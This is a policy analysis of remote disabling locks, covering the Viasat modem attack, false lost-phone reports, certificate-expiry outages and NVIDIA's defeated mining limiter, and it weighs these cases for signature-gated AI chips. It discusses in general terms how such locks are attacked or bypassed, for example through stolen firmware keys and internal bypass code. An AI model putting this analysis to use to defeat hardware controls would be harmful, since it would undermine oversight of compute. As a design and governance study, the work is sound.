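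The dealership was slow to understand what was happening. In mid-February its staff noticed odd changes in the business records, including a car newly registered to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. When customers began to call, the dealership thought the cars had mechanical problems. Then somebody noticed a $130,000 order for parts from the company that makes the devices. Cluley says the disruption lasted five days in the last week of February and ended when the dealership reset its employees' passwords. That was perhaps two weeks after the first sign of trouble, and by then customers had missed work without pay, called tow trucks and disconnected their batteries to silence the horns.

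Police traced the man by comparing his internet address with Pay Technologies' login records. Afterwards the dealership gave fewer employees access and planned to reset passwords whenever somebody left. These changes should keep out former staff, but any employee who still has access could presumably disable every car.

### Viasat's modems

The largest known case began on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says that large numbers of modems across Europe began dropping off the network at about 6.15 a.m. Ukrainian time and kept doing so for about 45 minutes. The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine, including most of those whose modems had been active, and tens of thousands elsewhere.

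The intruder had entered the ground network through a misconfigured remote-access system, reached the part where staff manage the modems, and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to many modems at once. The commands overwrote data that a modem needs to connect. They belonged to the tools for looking after customers' equipment and do not seem to have been designed as a kill switch, but they worked as one once the intruder could send them.

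British, EU and American statements attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media, but researchers disputed parts of Viasat's technical account. Viasat said it had found no tampering with the modems' software. The Spanish security researcher Ruben Santamarta took apart an attacked modem, found only "garbage" in its main memory, and concluded that the intruder had installed malware that erases data. Valentino reports this in the magazine Aerospace America and also quotes Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University, who saw no evidence for Viasat's claim that some modems had first flooded the network with traffic. Viasat's own security chiefs later described "the deployment of malware against terminals" when announcing a talk, Saunders and Colaluca's *Defending KA-SAT*, so Santamarta was evidently right about the malware.

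Getting customers back online took much longer than the attack. Viasat says it fully stabilised the network within several days, and Valentino takes this as the time needed to restore most connections. But stabilising the network did not repair the disabled modems. A factory reset could restore them, and some received a fix over the air, but Viasat judged that a new modem was quicker for many customers. By 30 March, almost five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors and was still supplying more.

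The German wind turbine maker Enercon was an accidental victim. It lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to the wind-power site REVE. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* reports that many wind farms had no backup link. Enercon sent technicians to replace the modems and moved some sites to mobile networks. Enercon's *Over 50 per cent of WECs back online* reported that 677 wind farms were back online on 22 March and 618 were not. More than 95 percent of turbines were later reconnected, according to REVE's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*.

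The turbines failed open, meaning they kept generating power throughout the outage, because they could regulate themselves without the link. Grid operators could still control them through other channels, and Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability, Power Technology reported. Enercon mainly lost the ability to detect faults remotely. If the turbines had needed a fresh authorisation every week over the satellite link, nearly half of the wind farms would still have been idle on 22 March, unless the authorisations had arrived another way.

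### Oslo's bus test

Viasat's attacker used a maintenance channel as an off switch, and many machines now have one. Deere, for example, has a link to its tractors that lets dealers update software. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, checked whether its buses had such a channel. It drove a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL into a mine, where outside signals could not interfere with the test.

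Ruter found that Yutong could access its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software remotely. Ruter did not report anyone using this access to stop a bus, and Yutong said it uses the data only for maintenance and improvement. Ruter announced stricter security requirements for future purchases.

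Much of the public discussion was about whether a Chinese company, or the Chinese government through it, might one day stop Norway's buses. The test examined what the connection allows, not what anyone intends, so it could not answer that. But the Viasat attack suggests the maker's intentions are only part of the risk, because an intruder in Yutong's systems might be able to do whatever Yutong can.

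### False reports of lost phones

An attacker may be able to get a phone blacklisted by falsely reporting it lost, without breaking into anything. A team led by Min-Yue Chen and Guan-Hua Tu at Michigan State University studied how well American operators guard against this. Their paper, *Insecurity of Lost/Stolen Phone Reporting Services*, won the best paper award at MobiSys 2026, a mobile computing conference.

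The researchers examined the three major US operators and the smaller brands that resell their service. They found six vulnerabilities in the devices, the operators' reporting systems and the way operators share their blacklists. The most important one for remote disabling is that operators do too little to check who is making a report and whether that person owns the device. Lorditch (2026) writes in *Security flaws could block devices from cellular networks* that some systems let people report devices that were not on their own subscription.

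The GSMA recommends that operators take the IMEI from the caller's own records, which would prevent some of this, but operators need not do so. According to Lorditch, neither the GSMA nor 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, sets a standard for verifying the reporter's identity or ownership of the device. The entries that operators exchange also contain too little information for one operator to tell that another has accepted a suspicious report. A weak check at one company can therefore block a device on other companies' networks.

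The team demonstrated two attacks on working 4G and 5G networks, one of them against home alarms. Many alarm systems use Wi-Fi and keep a mobile connection as a backup, and the researchers showed that a false report could get the backup blocked. If the Wi-Fi then fails, the alarm cannot reach the owner or the monitoring centre. Two providers that together have more than 41 percent of the US market use modem chips that are vulnerable to this attack. The share of homes at risk could be lower if some of their equipment uses other chips.

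A homeowner would probably not notice that a backup connection had failed while the Wi-Fi was working. The same modems are in water and electricity meters, industrial sensors and medical monitors, where a failure may also go unnoticed because nobody is looking at a screen.

The other attack targeted new flagship phones. Using a Samsung Galaxy Z Fold7, the researchers showed that an attacker could obtain a phone's identity number before the model went on sale and get a legitimate phone blocked. They did not block phones in large numbers. Spoiling a product launch would presumably require a separate report for each phone, and any operator that tracked loss reports by model should notice thousands of them for a phone that had just gone on sale.

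According to MobiSys' *Accepted Papers* (2026), the conference's reviewers praised the work, but some doubted whether such attacks would be practical or worth the cost, because an attacker has to combine several weaknesses. They also questioned how long the disruption would last. For phones, that depends mostly on how quickly the operator that made the entry agrees to remove it.

The study shows that false reports can work, but not how often people make them. In one unverified post on the forum of the British operator O2, a customer described losing all signal after somebody passed the security checks on his account and reported his phone stolen (Chris_E, *Someone accessed my account and reported my phone stolen, why?*). He said he had the phone unblocked by the next day. Operators could work out how common such blocks are by counting those they reversed because the owner had never reported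 a loss.

The researchers propose four remedies:

- 3GPP should test more thoroughly how well devices protect their IMEIs.
- Operators should use outside identity-checking services to verify who is making a report.
- Online reporting systems should require several kinds of evidence that the person owns the device.
- Operators should tighten the security of the shared register and record more about where each entry came from.

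The GSMA has acknowledged the findings and passed them to its device security group. Tu wants to make false reports harder to file without obstructing honest ones. This is difficult because people reporting a stolen phone have often just lost the device that would receive a security code.

### What each system lacked

| Case | Check on who gave the order | Second person's approval | Limit on how many devices one person could reach | How service returned |
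|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas cars | A password, which a colleague's login satisfied | None | None within the dealership's system | The dealership reset passwords after five days |
| Viasat modems | Access to the management network | Apparently none | The boundary of one part of the network | Updates and new modems, over weeks |
| False loss reports | Different at each operator, and often weak | None; other operators may copy the entry | One device per report, but on many networks | The operator that made the entry has to remove it |

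Requiring two people to approve each order would probably have stopped the man in the Texas case, since he would have needed two colleagues' passwords. A daily limit would have reduced the damage even with one password. He disabled about 20 cars a day for five days. If the system had required a manager's approval for more than five a day, he would have disabled about 25 in total, and the first refused order might have alerted somebody. Such a limit would cause a lender little trouble, because repossessing a car is hardly ever urgent.

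The Viasat attack stayed inside one consumer section of the network, which the Italian company Skylogic ran for Viasat, and Viasat's government and aviation customers on the same satellite kept their service. Within that section, nothing seems to have stopped one intruder from reaching tens of thousands of modems. Santamarta told Valentino that nobody should be able to compromise a whole network from a single point of access. Falco thought the break-in would not have mattered if the network had verified every command, even those from inside. But Melody Champlin of the security firm IronNet pointed out that each extra check makes it harder for staff to keep customers connected.

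### What several signatures would add

A signature-gated chip would be much better than these systems at checking who sent an authorisation. A former employee with a colleague's password could not produce a valid signature unless the password opened a computer that held the signing key. The signing bodies could also keep their keys offline because they need to sign only once a week, whereas a satellite operator manages its modems all day and needs its tools connected.

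But a signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that the person was authorised or had been told the truth. This matters most if each licence names a chip, as in Petrie's design. Much as a stranger can report somebody else's phone as lost, a competitor could then send the regulator a forged report that a company had smuggled its chips, and the regulator might let the company's licences lapse. Buterin's signatures name no chip, so the signing bodies could not respond to a false accusation by stopping only one company's chips.

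How much protection it gives to require several signatures depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance each year of taking control of each of three signing bodies, independently of the others. If the chips need all three signatures, an attacker who wants to keep them running during a pause must control all three bodies, which has a chance of less than one in 100,000. An attacker who wants to stop the chips needs to control only one, which has a chance of about 6 percent. If any two signatures are enough, either attacker must control two bodies, which has a chance of about 0.12 percent.

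Buterin's three-out-of-three rule is like requiring two people to start a car, whereas the customers in Texas needed a rule requiring two people to stop one. An attacker who wants a stoppage doesn't have to steal a key, only to keep one body from signing until the last signature expires. It is also optimistic to assume that the three bodies would be independent. If they bought their signing equipment from one supplier or hired the same contractor to run it, as Viasat relied on Skylogic, one break-in might reach all of them.

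Requiring several signatures does not limit how many devices one act can affect, and on this measure Buterin's scheme does worse than any system in the table. The Texan with the password could reach at most 2,300 cars, while a missing signature would stop every gated chip in the world. Designers could reduce the number stopped at once by spreading the chips' renewal dates over the week. One missed day would then stop about a seventh of the chips and give the owners of the rest some warning. A deliberate pause would take up to a week longer to complete, which hardly matters if it is meant to last a year or more.

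The chips compare well on two other points, detection and recovery. Texas Auto Center took days to realise that somebody was disabling its cars, but if the signatures have to appear on a public blockchain, everybody can see when one is missing. Recovery should also be quicker than it was for Viasat's customers, because a chip that has stopped for lack of a signature is undamaged and can start again as soon as a valid one arrives.

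That holds only if the attacker targets the weekly signatures. Viasat's attacker used the maintenance channel, and AI chips have one too, because their makers issue new firmware. CNAS wants its security module to block any chip whose firmware is out of date, which gives owners a strong reason to install whatever the maker sends. If somebody stole the maker's key for approving firmware, they could distribute a version that ruined the chips or ignored the weekly signatures. Even if three international bodies guarded their own keys perfectly, they couldn't prevent this unless new firmware needed their signatures as well.

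## Equipment switched off by accident

Remote locks also stop equipment by accident. These accidents are easier to study than misuse because they often affect many customers at once and the operator usually has to explain what happened. The table lists nine well-documented failures and a tenth whose cause is still disputed.

| Date | What failed | Cause | Who was affected | Duration | Open or closed? |
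|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Microsoft's check for genuine copies of Windows | Unfinished code on live servers | Fewer than 12,000 computers | Almost 20 hours | Built to fail open, but the servers gave wrong answers; some features lost |
| March 2013 | SimCity's launch | Too many players for the servers | Number unknown | At least five days, on and off | Closed |
| May 2014 | Adobe's login service | Database maintenance | Up to 1.8 million subscribers | About 28 hours | Open for most installed programs, closed for people who had to sign in |
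| March 2018 | Oculus Rift headsets | Expired certificate | Apparently all owners | Most of a day | Closed |
| November 2018 | Windows 10 activation | Server fault | "A limited number", according to Microsoft | 15 to 40 hours | Mostly open |
| December 2018 | Ericsson software in mobile networks | Expired certificate | 25 million O2 customers, and operators in 11 countries | 4.4 hours (SoftBank) to 22.7 hours (O2) | Closed |
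| May 2019 | Firefox add-ons | Expired certificate | Millions of users | 15 to 21 hours for most | Closed for add-ons; the browser still worked |
| March 2025 | Two older Chromecast models | Expired certificate | Apparently all owners | About 5 days, or 11 for devices that owners had reset | Closed |
| July 2025 | Starlink | Failure of core network software | Unknown share of 6 million users | About 2.5 hours | Closed |
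| Late 2025 | Porsche cars in Russia | Disputed | Reportedly hundreds of cars | Varied | Closed |

### Servers that fail and servers that answer wrongly

In 2007, Microsoft's system for checking whether copies of Windows were genuine was designed to pass every copy if its servers did not respond. On 24 August, someone put unfinished code on the live servers, and they began to reject legitimate copies. The fail-open rule did not help because the servers were still responding. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, staff fixed new activations within half an hour by withdrawing the code, but validation kept failing and the company lacked the monitoring to notice. The fault ended late the next morning, according to Microsoft's *Update on Validation Issues*.

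The affected computers lost some visual effects and other extras but still received security updates. A wrong answer can also do harm because customers may believe it. One software developer in Germany commented under Microsoft's explanation that he had accused his son and his daughter's friend of stealing his licence key.

Something similar happened in November 2018, when Windows 10 Pro began reporting that legitimate owners had no valid licence. The Register (2018) found that most of those complaining had upgraded from an earlier version of Windows. Microsoft told Tom's Hardware, for *A Bug Appears to Deactivate Windows 10 Pro* (2018), that customers could keep using Windows and would get the fix automatically within 24 hours. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft fixes activation issue that invalidated Windows 10 Pro licenses* (2018) reports that some computers switched to the cheaper Home edition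 by themselves, which does not fit that reassurance. About 15 hours before Microsoft's statement, a customer had posted a reply from its support staff about the fault on the Microsoft Support Community (2018). The fault therefore lasted at least 15 hours, and perhaps 40 for the last people to get the fix.

In May 2014 an outage at Adobe, which sells Photoshop and other design programs by subscription, stopped some customers from working but not others. BBC's *Adobe apologises for global Creative Cloud failure* reports that database maintenance broke the services that needed a login. Adobe found the cause 20 hours after its first public notice and took another seven hours to repair it, according to Printweek's *Adobe Creative Cloud users suffer 24 hour outage*. Martin (2014) wrote that people running the installed desktop programs were fine. But staff at a film and video site could not get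 past the sign-in screen, according to their account in RedShark News' *Adobe's Creative Cloud outage* (2014), and Dice (2014) warned that anyone who signed out would be locked out. The programs kept working during the outage only on computers that already held an authorisation.

Players of the city-building game SimCity had to log in to the servers of its publisher, EA, before they could play, according to MCV's *EA apologises after SimCity server issues*. The servers could not cope with the number of paying customers at the launch on 5 March 2013. EA's studio head said that more people had played than in the test version, and in ways the studio had never seen, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sims 4 on the way, but will people forget the SimCity debacle?*. The studio raised server capacity by 120 percent in two days. By Sunday 10 March it had cut crashes by 92 percent, according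 to *SimCity climbing from launch wreckage* (2013), but some problems remained two days later. Ubisoft's games had stopped working in much the same way in 2010, but attackers caused that outage.

### Expired certificates

The closest parallel to a signature that fails to arrive is a certificate that expires. A certificate is a signed file that certifies a public key and states when that key is valid. Makers give certificates an end date partly to limit how long a stolen key is useful. Devices often rely on a chain of certificates, in which a built-in root certificate certifies an intermediate one, which in turn certifies a particular program or device. If one certificate expires, a device that checks dates will reject everything below it in the chain.

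At 4.30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside Ericsson software that the British operator O2 used to manage its customers' connections. All of O2's 25 million customers lost mobile data, and some had trouble with calls and texts. Ericsson had written the certificate into the program itself and had not told O2. The British regulator Ofcom concluded in *O2 network outage* (2019) that O2's testing was robust but could not have been expected to find the problem.

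The Japanese operator SoftBank, which had been running the software for nine months, detected the same fault nine minutes after O2's network failed. According to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018), operators in 11 countries had the same failure at the same time. SoftBank went back to an older version of the software and restored its network in under four and a half hours. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a fix, and O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, so its outage lasted five times as long.

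Mozilla's Firefox browser accepts only signed add-ons, the small programs that block adverts or add other features. Nearly all of the 15,000 or so add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, and they stopped working when it expired on 4 May 2019. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019) found in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* that the staff who ran the signing servers had expected the expiry and had already generated a replacement, but believed that Firefox did not check the dates. Mozilla had switched off the check for one kind of certificate after an earlier outage, but not for intermediate ones. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), nobody discovered the misunderstanding beforehand because the test plan did not cover how the browser would behave on future dates.

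The longest of these outages began on 9 March 2025, when Google's second-generation Chromecast and its Chromecast Audio stopped accepting video and sound from phones and computers. 9to5Google's *Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) reports that people feared Google had deliberately ended the products' lives. Google did not name the cause in its posts. Cyber Security News (2025) attributes the failure to the expiry of an intermediate certificate valid from 12 March 2015 to 9 March 2025.

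Monitoring helps only with the certificates it covers. Epic Games, the company behind Fortnite, was monitoring its certificates when one expired in April 2021, but the monitoring did not cover every place where staff had used that certificate. Epic acknowledged in *Expiration Date 4-6-2021* (2021) that too many internal services shared it.

### Why expiry stops every device at once

A mistaken command affects only the devices it targets. An operator who blacklists a copied IMEI blocks one number. On Ukraine's side, the whitelist cut off only users who had not registered. Microsoft's wrong responses in 2007 reached fewer than 12,000 computers because only computers that sent a request during the 20-hour fault could receive one. A careful operator can also send a new command to one percent of devices first and stop if something goes wrong.

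An expiry date can disable equipment without anyone sending a message, because every device already holds the same date and compares it with its own clock. That is why O2 and SoftBank failed together although they were thousands of miles apart. An operator cannot try out the date on a few customers first, but it can set the clocks forward on test machines, as Saint-Andre and Miller recommend. Recovery is also slower than withdrawing a command, since every device has to receive something new.

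How often devices check their certificates determines how suddenly they fail. Firefox checks add-ons about once every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so when a certificate expired, some people lost their add-ons at once and others much later. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that the company used this delay to quickly send out a change that suspended the check in browsers that had not yet made it. The repair was ready about 8.7 hours after the certificate expired. Without the earlier change, about 36 percent of running browsers would have lost their add-ons by then, if the checks were spread evenly over the day.

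### When the lock keeps out the repair

The expired certificate also blocked Oculus, which made the Rift virtual-reality headset, from sending updates in its usual way (Sophos News, 2018). Each owner therefore had to find a patch on the support site and install it by hand (Game Developer, *Oculus has a fix for the mass Oculus Rift outage*, 2018). Oculus had a repair by about midnight, but the headsets of owners who did not hear of it presumably remained unusable. According to bit-tech's *Ericsson certificate expiry downs mobile data networks*, engineers working on the Ericsson failure said that the expired certificate similarly prevented remote administration, so someone had to visit each system. Neither Ericsson nor Ofcom has confirmed this.

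Mozilla's repair was itself an add-on, of a kind the company can install remotely. Firefox would have rejected it under the old certificate, so Mozilla signed it with the new one. Making the new certificate required Mozilla's root key, which was kept offline in a secure place that an engineer had to drive to. The team then made a few false starts, each of which took an hour or two of testing. After its release, the repair took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most people. People who used Firefox on phones, or who had turned off the feature that delivered the repair, had to wait for a new version of the browser. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored.

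Many Chromecast owners made the problem worse by resetting their devices to factory settings, because a reset Chromecast could not be set up again. People on Google's forum complained that the company's help pages had told them to do this. By 11 March, some owners on the forum were using an unofficial workaround. Google (2025) started sending out repaired software on 13 March and expected it to reach every connected device the next day. Owners who had reset their devices also needed a new version of Google's phone app, which did not reach everyone until 20 March.

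If a gated chip lacks only its weekly signature, a courier could bring it. Replacing an expired certificate on the chip is harder, because the chip also has to accept the replacement as valid. If the chip uses that certificate to verify both signatures and new firmware, it will reject the firmware needed to repair it.

Eric Rescorla, then Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that Mozilla needed a way to send updates that works even when everything else is down. For a chip, that would mean a separate repair key, kept offline, and a small part of the chip that keeps checking messages after the rest has stopped. Anyone who stole the repair key might be able to defeat the lock, though, so its owners would have to guard it as closely as the signing keys, which would slow repairs. If three bodies each had to fetch a key from a vault, as Mozilla's engineer did, the repair would have to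 wait for the slowest.

### Starlink's outage and Porsche's alarms

On 24 July 2025 the Starlink network failed for about two and a half hours. Starlink's vice-president of engineering blamed internal software services that run the core network, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick (2025). Malik reports in *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide* that connectivity fell to 16 percent of normal. A reseller later blamed a software upgrade to computers on the ground, according to ISPreview. The terminals were not at fault, but the effect on users was the same as if SpaceX had refused service to most of its customers at once.

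*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes terminals reconnecting gradually and in no clear regional pattern. The outage would therefore have lasted longer for some customers than the official figure.

The cause is less clear in the Porsche case. In late November and early December 2025, Russian media reported that hundreds of Porsches had stalled or would not start. Dealers traced the trouble to the satellite alarm, an anti-theft tracker that can block the engine. Rolf, a large Russian dealer group, said the alarms had lost their connection and did not rule out deliberate interference, but nobody has published evidence of it. Other possible causes are Russia's own jamming of satellite signals and a lapse in support for the alarms, since Porsche stopped deliveries to Russia in 2022.

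If the alarm treated a lost signal as an attempted theft, the lock was fail-closed and the shutdown was an accident, but if somebody sent the cars an order to stop, it was misuse. The alarms' logs, if they keep any, should show whether a command arrived before the engines stopped, and the alarm service's operator could say whether it sent one.

### A week's signature against the recorded outages

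Suppose that a chip's signature is valid for one week, and that the chip starts trying to get a new one some hours before the old one expires, retrying until it succeeds. If chips start 24 hours early, an outage at the source of signatures would not stop any of them unless it lasted at least 24 hours.

If an outage lasts longer than the head start, the share of chips that stop depends on how much time each has left when the outage begins. If renewals are spread evenly, the time left is spread evenly between R and 168 hours, where R is the head start in hours. In an outage of D hours, the chips with less than D hours left will stop. Their share is (D − R) / (168 − R), which reaches 100 percent when D is 168. A 28-hour outage with a 24-hour head start would stop 4/144 of the chips, or about 3 percent.

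| Outage, treated as a failure to issue signatures | Length | Chips stopped, renewal 24 hours early | Chips stopped, renewal 72 hours early | Chips stopped, renewal 120 hours early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink 2025 | 2.5 hours | None | None | None |
| SoftBank 2018 | 4.4 hours | None | None | None |
| Microsoft validation 2007 | 19.8 hours | None | None | None |
| Firefox 2019, most users | 15 to 21 hours | None | None | None |
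| Oculus 2018 | Most of a day | None | None | None |
| O2 2018 | 22.7 hours | None | None | None |
| Adobe 2014 | 28 hours | 3% | None | None |
| Windows 10 activation 2018 | Up to 40 hours | Up to 11% | None | None |
| Chromecast 2025 | About 120 hours | 67% | 50% | None, but with no margin |
| Chromecast 2025, after a reset | About 264 hours | All | All | All |

A 24-hour head start leaves little margin, since the O2 outage would have ended little more than an hour before chips began to stop. With 72 hours, only the Chromecast failure would have stopped any chips. The effect of SimCity's trouble is hard to judge because it lasted at least five days but was intermittent, and a chip that keeps trying needs only one success. If each hourly attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, about 8 percent of chips would fail for 24 hours in a row, and about one in 2,000 would fail for 72.

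Under Buterin's proposal, one signature serves every chip and all the renewals fall due together, so the percentages become probabilities. An outage as long as Adobe's, starting at a random moment, would have a 3 percent chance of stopping every gated chip in the world and would otherwise stop none.

To renew week-long signatures early, the signing bodies would have to sign more often. They would sign every six days for a 24-hour head start, every four days for 72 hours and every two days for 120 hours. A deliberate pause would still take full effect within a week of the last signature. Buterin's sketch asks for signatures each week. If each is valid for exactly a week, there is no head start, and even an outage as short as Starlink's could stop the chips if it came at the wrong time.

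A power cut or an expired certificate can remove the head start. A power cut during the outage would wipe the allowance of chips built to Petrie's 2025 design, leaving their owner in the same position as an Adobe customer who had signed out. An expired certificate can invalidate a signature that a chip already holds, as one did to the signatures on Firefox's add-ons. The signing system could guard against this by refusing to issue any signature that outlasts the certificate behind it. The bodies would then learn of the coming expiry when a renewal was refused, with the whole head start left before the first chip stopped.

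### Whose records would give a failure rate

The ten failures in the first table are the ones that made the news. The table leaves out short outages of obscure services and certificates renewed in time, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, meaning the hours of use lost as a share of the hours of service due.

For estimating failure rates, telecoms regulators have the best data on how many users lose service and for how long. British operators have to notify Ofcom of significant outages, and since the O2 failure Ofcom also asks them how they manage the expiry of certificates. *Administrative Guidance to SoftBank Corp. on Appropriate Responses to Telecommunications Incident* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives both figures for a later SoftBank failure, in which up to 214,000 users could not make calls for 17 hours and 38 minutes. In O2's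 outage, each customer lost 22.7 hours of service, or 0.26 percent of the year. If that was O2's only failure on that scale in ten years, customers lost about 0.026 percent of service time over the decade.

Licensing servers are a closer match to a signing body. Microsoft knows how many requests its activation servers receive and how many they have wrongly refused. Adobe already lists outages on a public status page, according to its *Can’t access Creative Cloud services*, and could add the number of subscribers who were unable to work. SpaceX could also publish the number of subscribers affected by Starlink outages. Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Starlink Says Network Restored After Outage* (2025) notes that the company did not give this number for the July failure.

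Calculating how often expiring certificates cause failures requires the total number that expired on equipment in use, whether or not anything went wrong. Rescorla wanted Mozilla to make an inventory of everything in Firefox that could fail on a set date. Ericsson and Google could make such lists for their own products and count how many dates passed without trouble. O2 could not have done this for Ericsson's software because it did not know the software contained the certificate.

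Designers of a gated chip mostly need to know how often a signing service would be down for longer than the head start. Suppose that 20 licensing services had each run for ten years without an outage of more than 72 hours. By the usual rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent a year per service. If each of Buterin's three bodies failed independently at that rate, the chance of an outage long enough to threaten the chips would be about 4.4 percent a year.

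## How far the record carries over to AI chips

Games, tractors, phones and satellite terminals all differ from AI chips in ways that could make a lock on the chips easier or harder to keep in place. The closest precedent is a lock that NVIDIA put on its graphics cards in 2021, because graphics cards use much the same kind of processor as AI chips, and NVIDIA designed the hardware, the firmware and the lock.

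### NVIDIA's mining limiter

In early 2021, gamers were competing for graphics cards with people mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid computers for guessing the answers to puzzles. NVIDIA responded with a limiter that cut a card's mining speed roughly in half when the card detected Ethereum mining, without slowing games. The limiter first appeared on the RTX 3060, a $329 card launched that February. Notebookcheck gives about 25 million guesses a second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million without it. NVIDIA also sold special cards for mining, and Vortez's *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* describes the limiter as one half of a plan to push large mining operations towards those cards.

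The GeForce RTX 3060's ETH mining limiter combined changes to the hardware, the card's built-in software and the driver (the program through which the operating system controls the card), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that NVIDIA had told journalists the limiter was "not just a driver thing", because the three parts had to complete a secure handshake.

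NVIDIA itself undid the limiter about three weeks after the launch. It released a test driver to developers and testers of early Windows versions that let RTX 3060 cards mine at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but many other sites already had copies. Miners had been claiming for days that they had beaten the limiter, but some of them turned out to be mining a different currency (Tyson 2021, *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*).

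NVIDIA then put revised versions of the limiter on almost all cards of that generation. Makers of mining software restored the lost mining speed in stages.

| Date | What happened | Share of full mining speed available to owners |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | NVIDIA released the test driver by mistake | 100% on some RTX 3060 cards |
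| August 2021 | Outside software defeated part of the revised limiter | About 70% |
| Early May 2022 | Outside software defeated the rest | 100%, except on two newer models |
| Later in May 2022 | Outside software defeated most of a third version | 90% on those two models |

TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that an outside testing team confirmed the full recovery in early May. The 90 percent in the last row is the software maker's own figure, reported in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

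Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022. Someone who bought a revised card at the start of June 2021 and mined until then would have had roughly two and a half months at 50 percent speed, eight and a half at 70 percent and four and a half at full speed, or about 75 percent of the card's potential output. The limiter's reduction of about a quarter may have been enough to make these cards less attractive to miners, but a compute pause has to take away at least 90 percent.

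People defeated the limiter with software, without having to open the cards one at a time, though huge numbers of them were spread over the world. This is the most worrying part for a chip lock, because a licence check implemented in firmware and drivers, like the one Petrie proposed in 2024, might have the same weakness.

NVIDIA's engineers evidently had code that switched the limiter off, which they needed for their own work, and an accidental driver release made it public. The maker of a signature-gated chip would also need to test chips without waiting for three international bodies to sign, so it would have a similar bypass to protect.

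The limiter was, however, an easier target than a chip lock would be, for two reasons. It had to recognise one kind of task, mining, and Petrie's licence check would not need to recognise tasks. The limiter also let the card run everything else at full speed, so miners had a working machine to experiment on, whereas an unlicensed chip would not compute at all.

### What is different about a chip

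| | Equipment in the record | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Need for an outside network | Complete for a Starlink terminal, partial for a phone | None |
| Where the equipment is | With millions of owners, or on a battlefield | Mostly in large data centres |
| Who wants to defeat the lock | Hobbyists, thieves, small firms, one army | Smugglers, rich companies and states |
| Cost of defeating the lock on the next unit | Nothing for a game; unknown for a tractor | Depends on whether the lock is in software or silicon |
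| Need for the maker | High for ASML's machines, low for a phone | Low for the chips already bought, high for the next ones |

Network refusal has the strongest record of the four designs, but it works only on equipment that needs an outside network. An AI chip needs only electricity, cooling and a connection to other chips in the same building, so its owner can disconnect the building from the internet and lose only convenience.

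Network refusal does work against people who rent chips. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, that the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. A cloud company can close such an account, and the customer has no hardware to tamper with. The US Commerce Department brought in rules on remote access in November 2026 for this reason, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The cloud company still has to find out who its customer is, and SpaceX struggled with this until the whitelist. During a compute pause, the cloud companies would also have to stop.

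A lock is easier to enforce when the chips are concentrated in large data centres. In the same interview, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said that AI runs in ever larger data centres, most of them then in the United States. By a rough estimate, a chip like the H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. Inspectors could also test a sample of the chips at a site, which nobody could do with stolen phones. If 1 percent of the chips had altered locks, testing 300 at random would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), as long as the inspectors could recognise an altered chip.

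C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted NVIDIA chips were still reaching China through university purchases and through countries in Southeast Asia. Its report also examines who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of hardware. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling and says it complies with the export laws. The purchases C4ADS traced in detail were far smaller, totaling $13.4 million between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy fewer than 500 chips, too few to train a leading model.

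Large owners of AI chips can afford to spend heavily on defeating a lock. A company with 100,000 chips at $30,000 each has spent $3 billion on them. One percent of that would be $30 million, probably far more than anybody ever spent on defeating the mining limiter or Denuvo. But large companies also have more to lose, since they need permits, auditors and insurance and want the maker's next generation of chips, which gives the maker leverage over them. A Chinese firm that already cannot legally buy the chips has no such relationship to protect.

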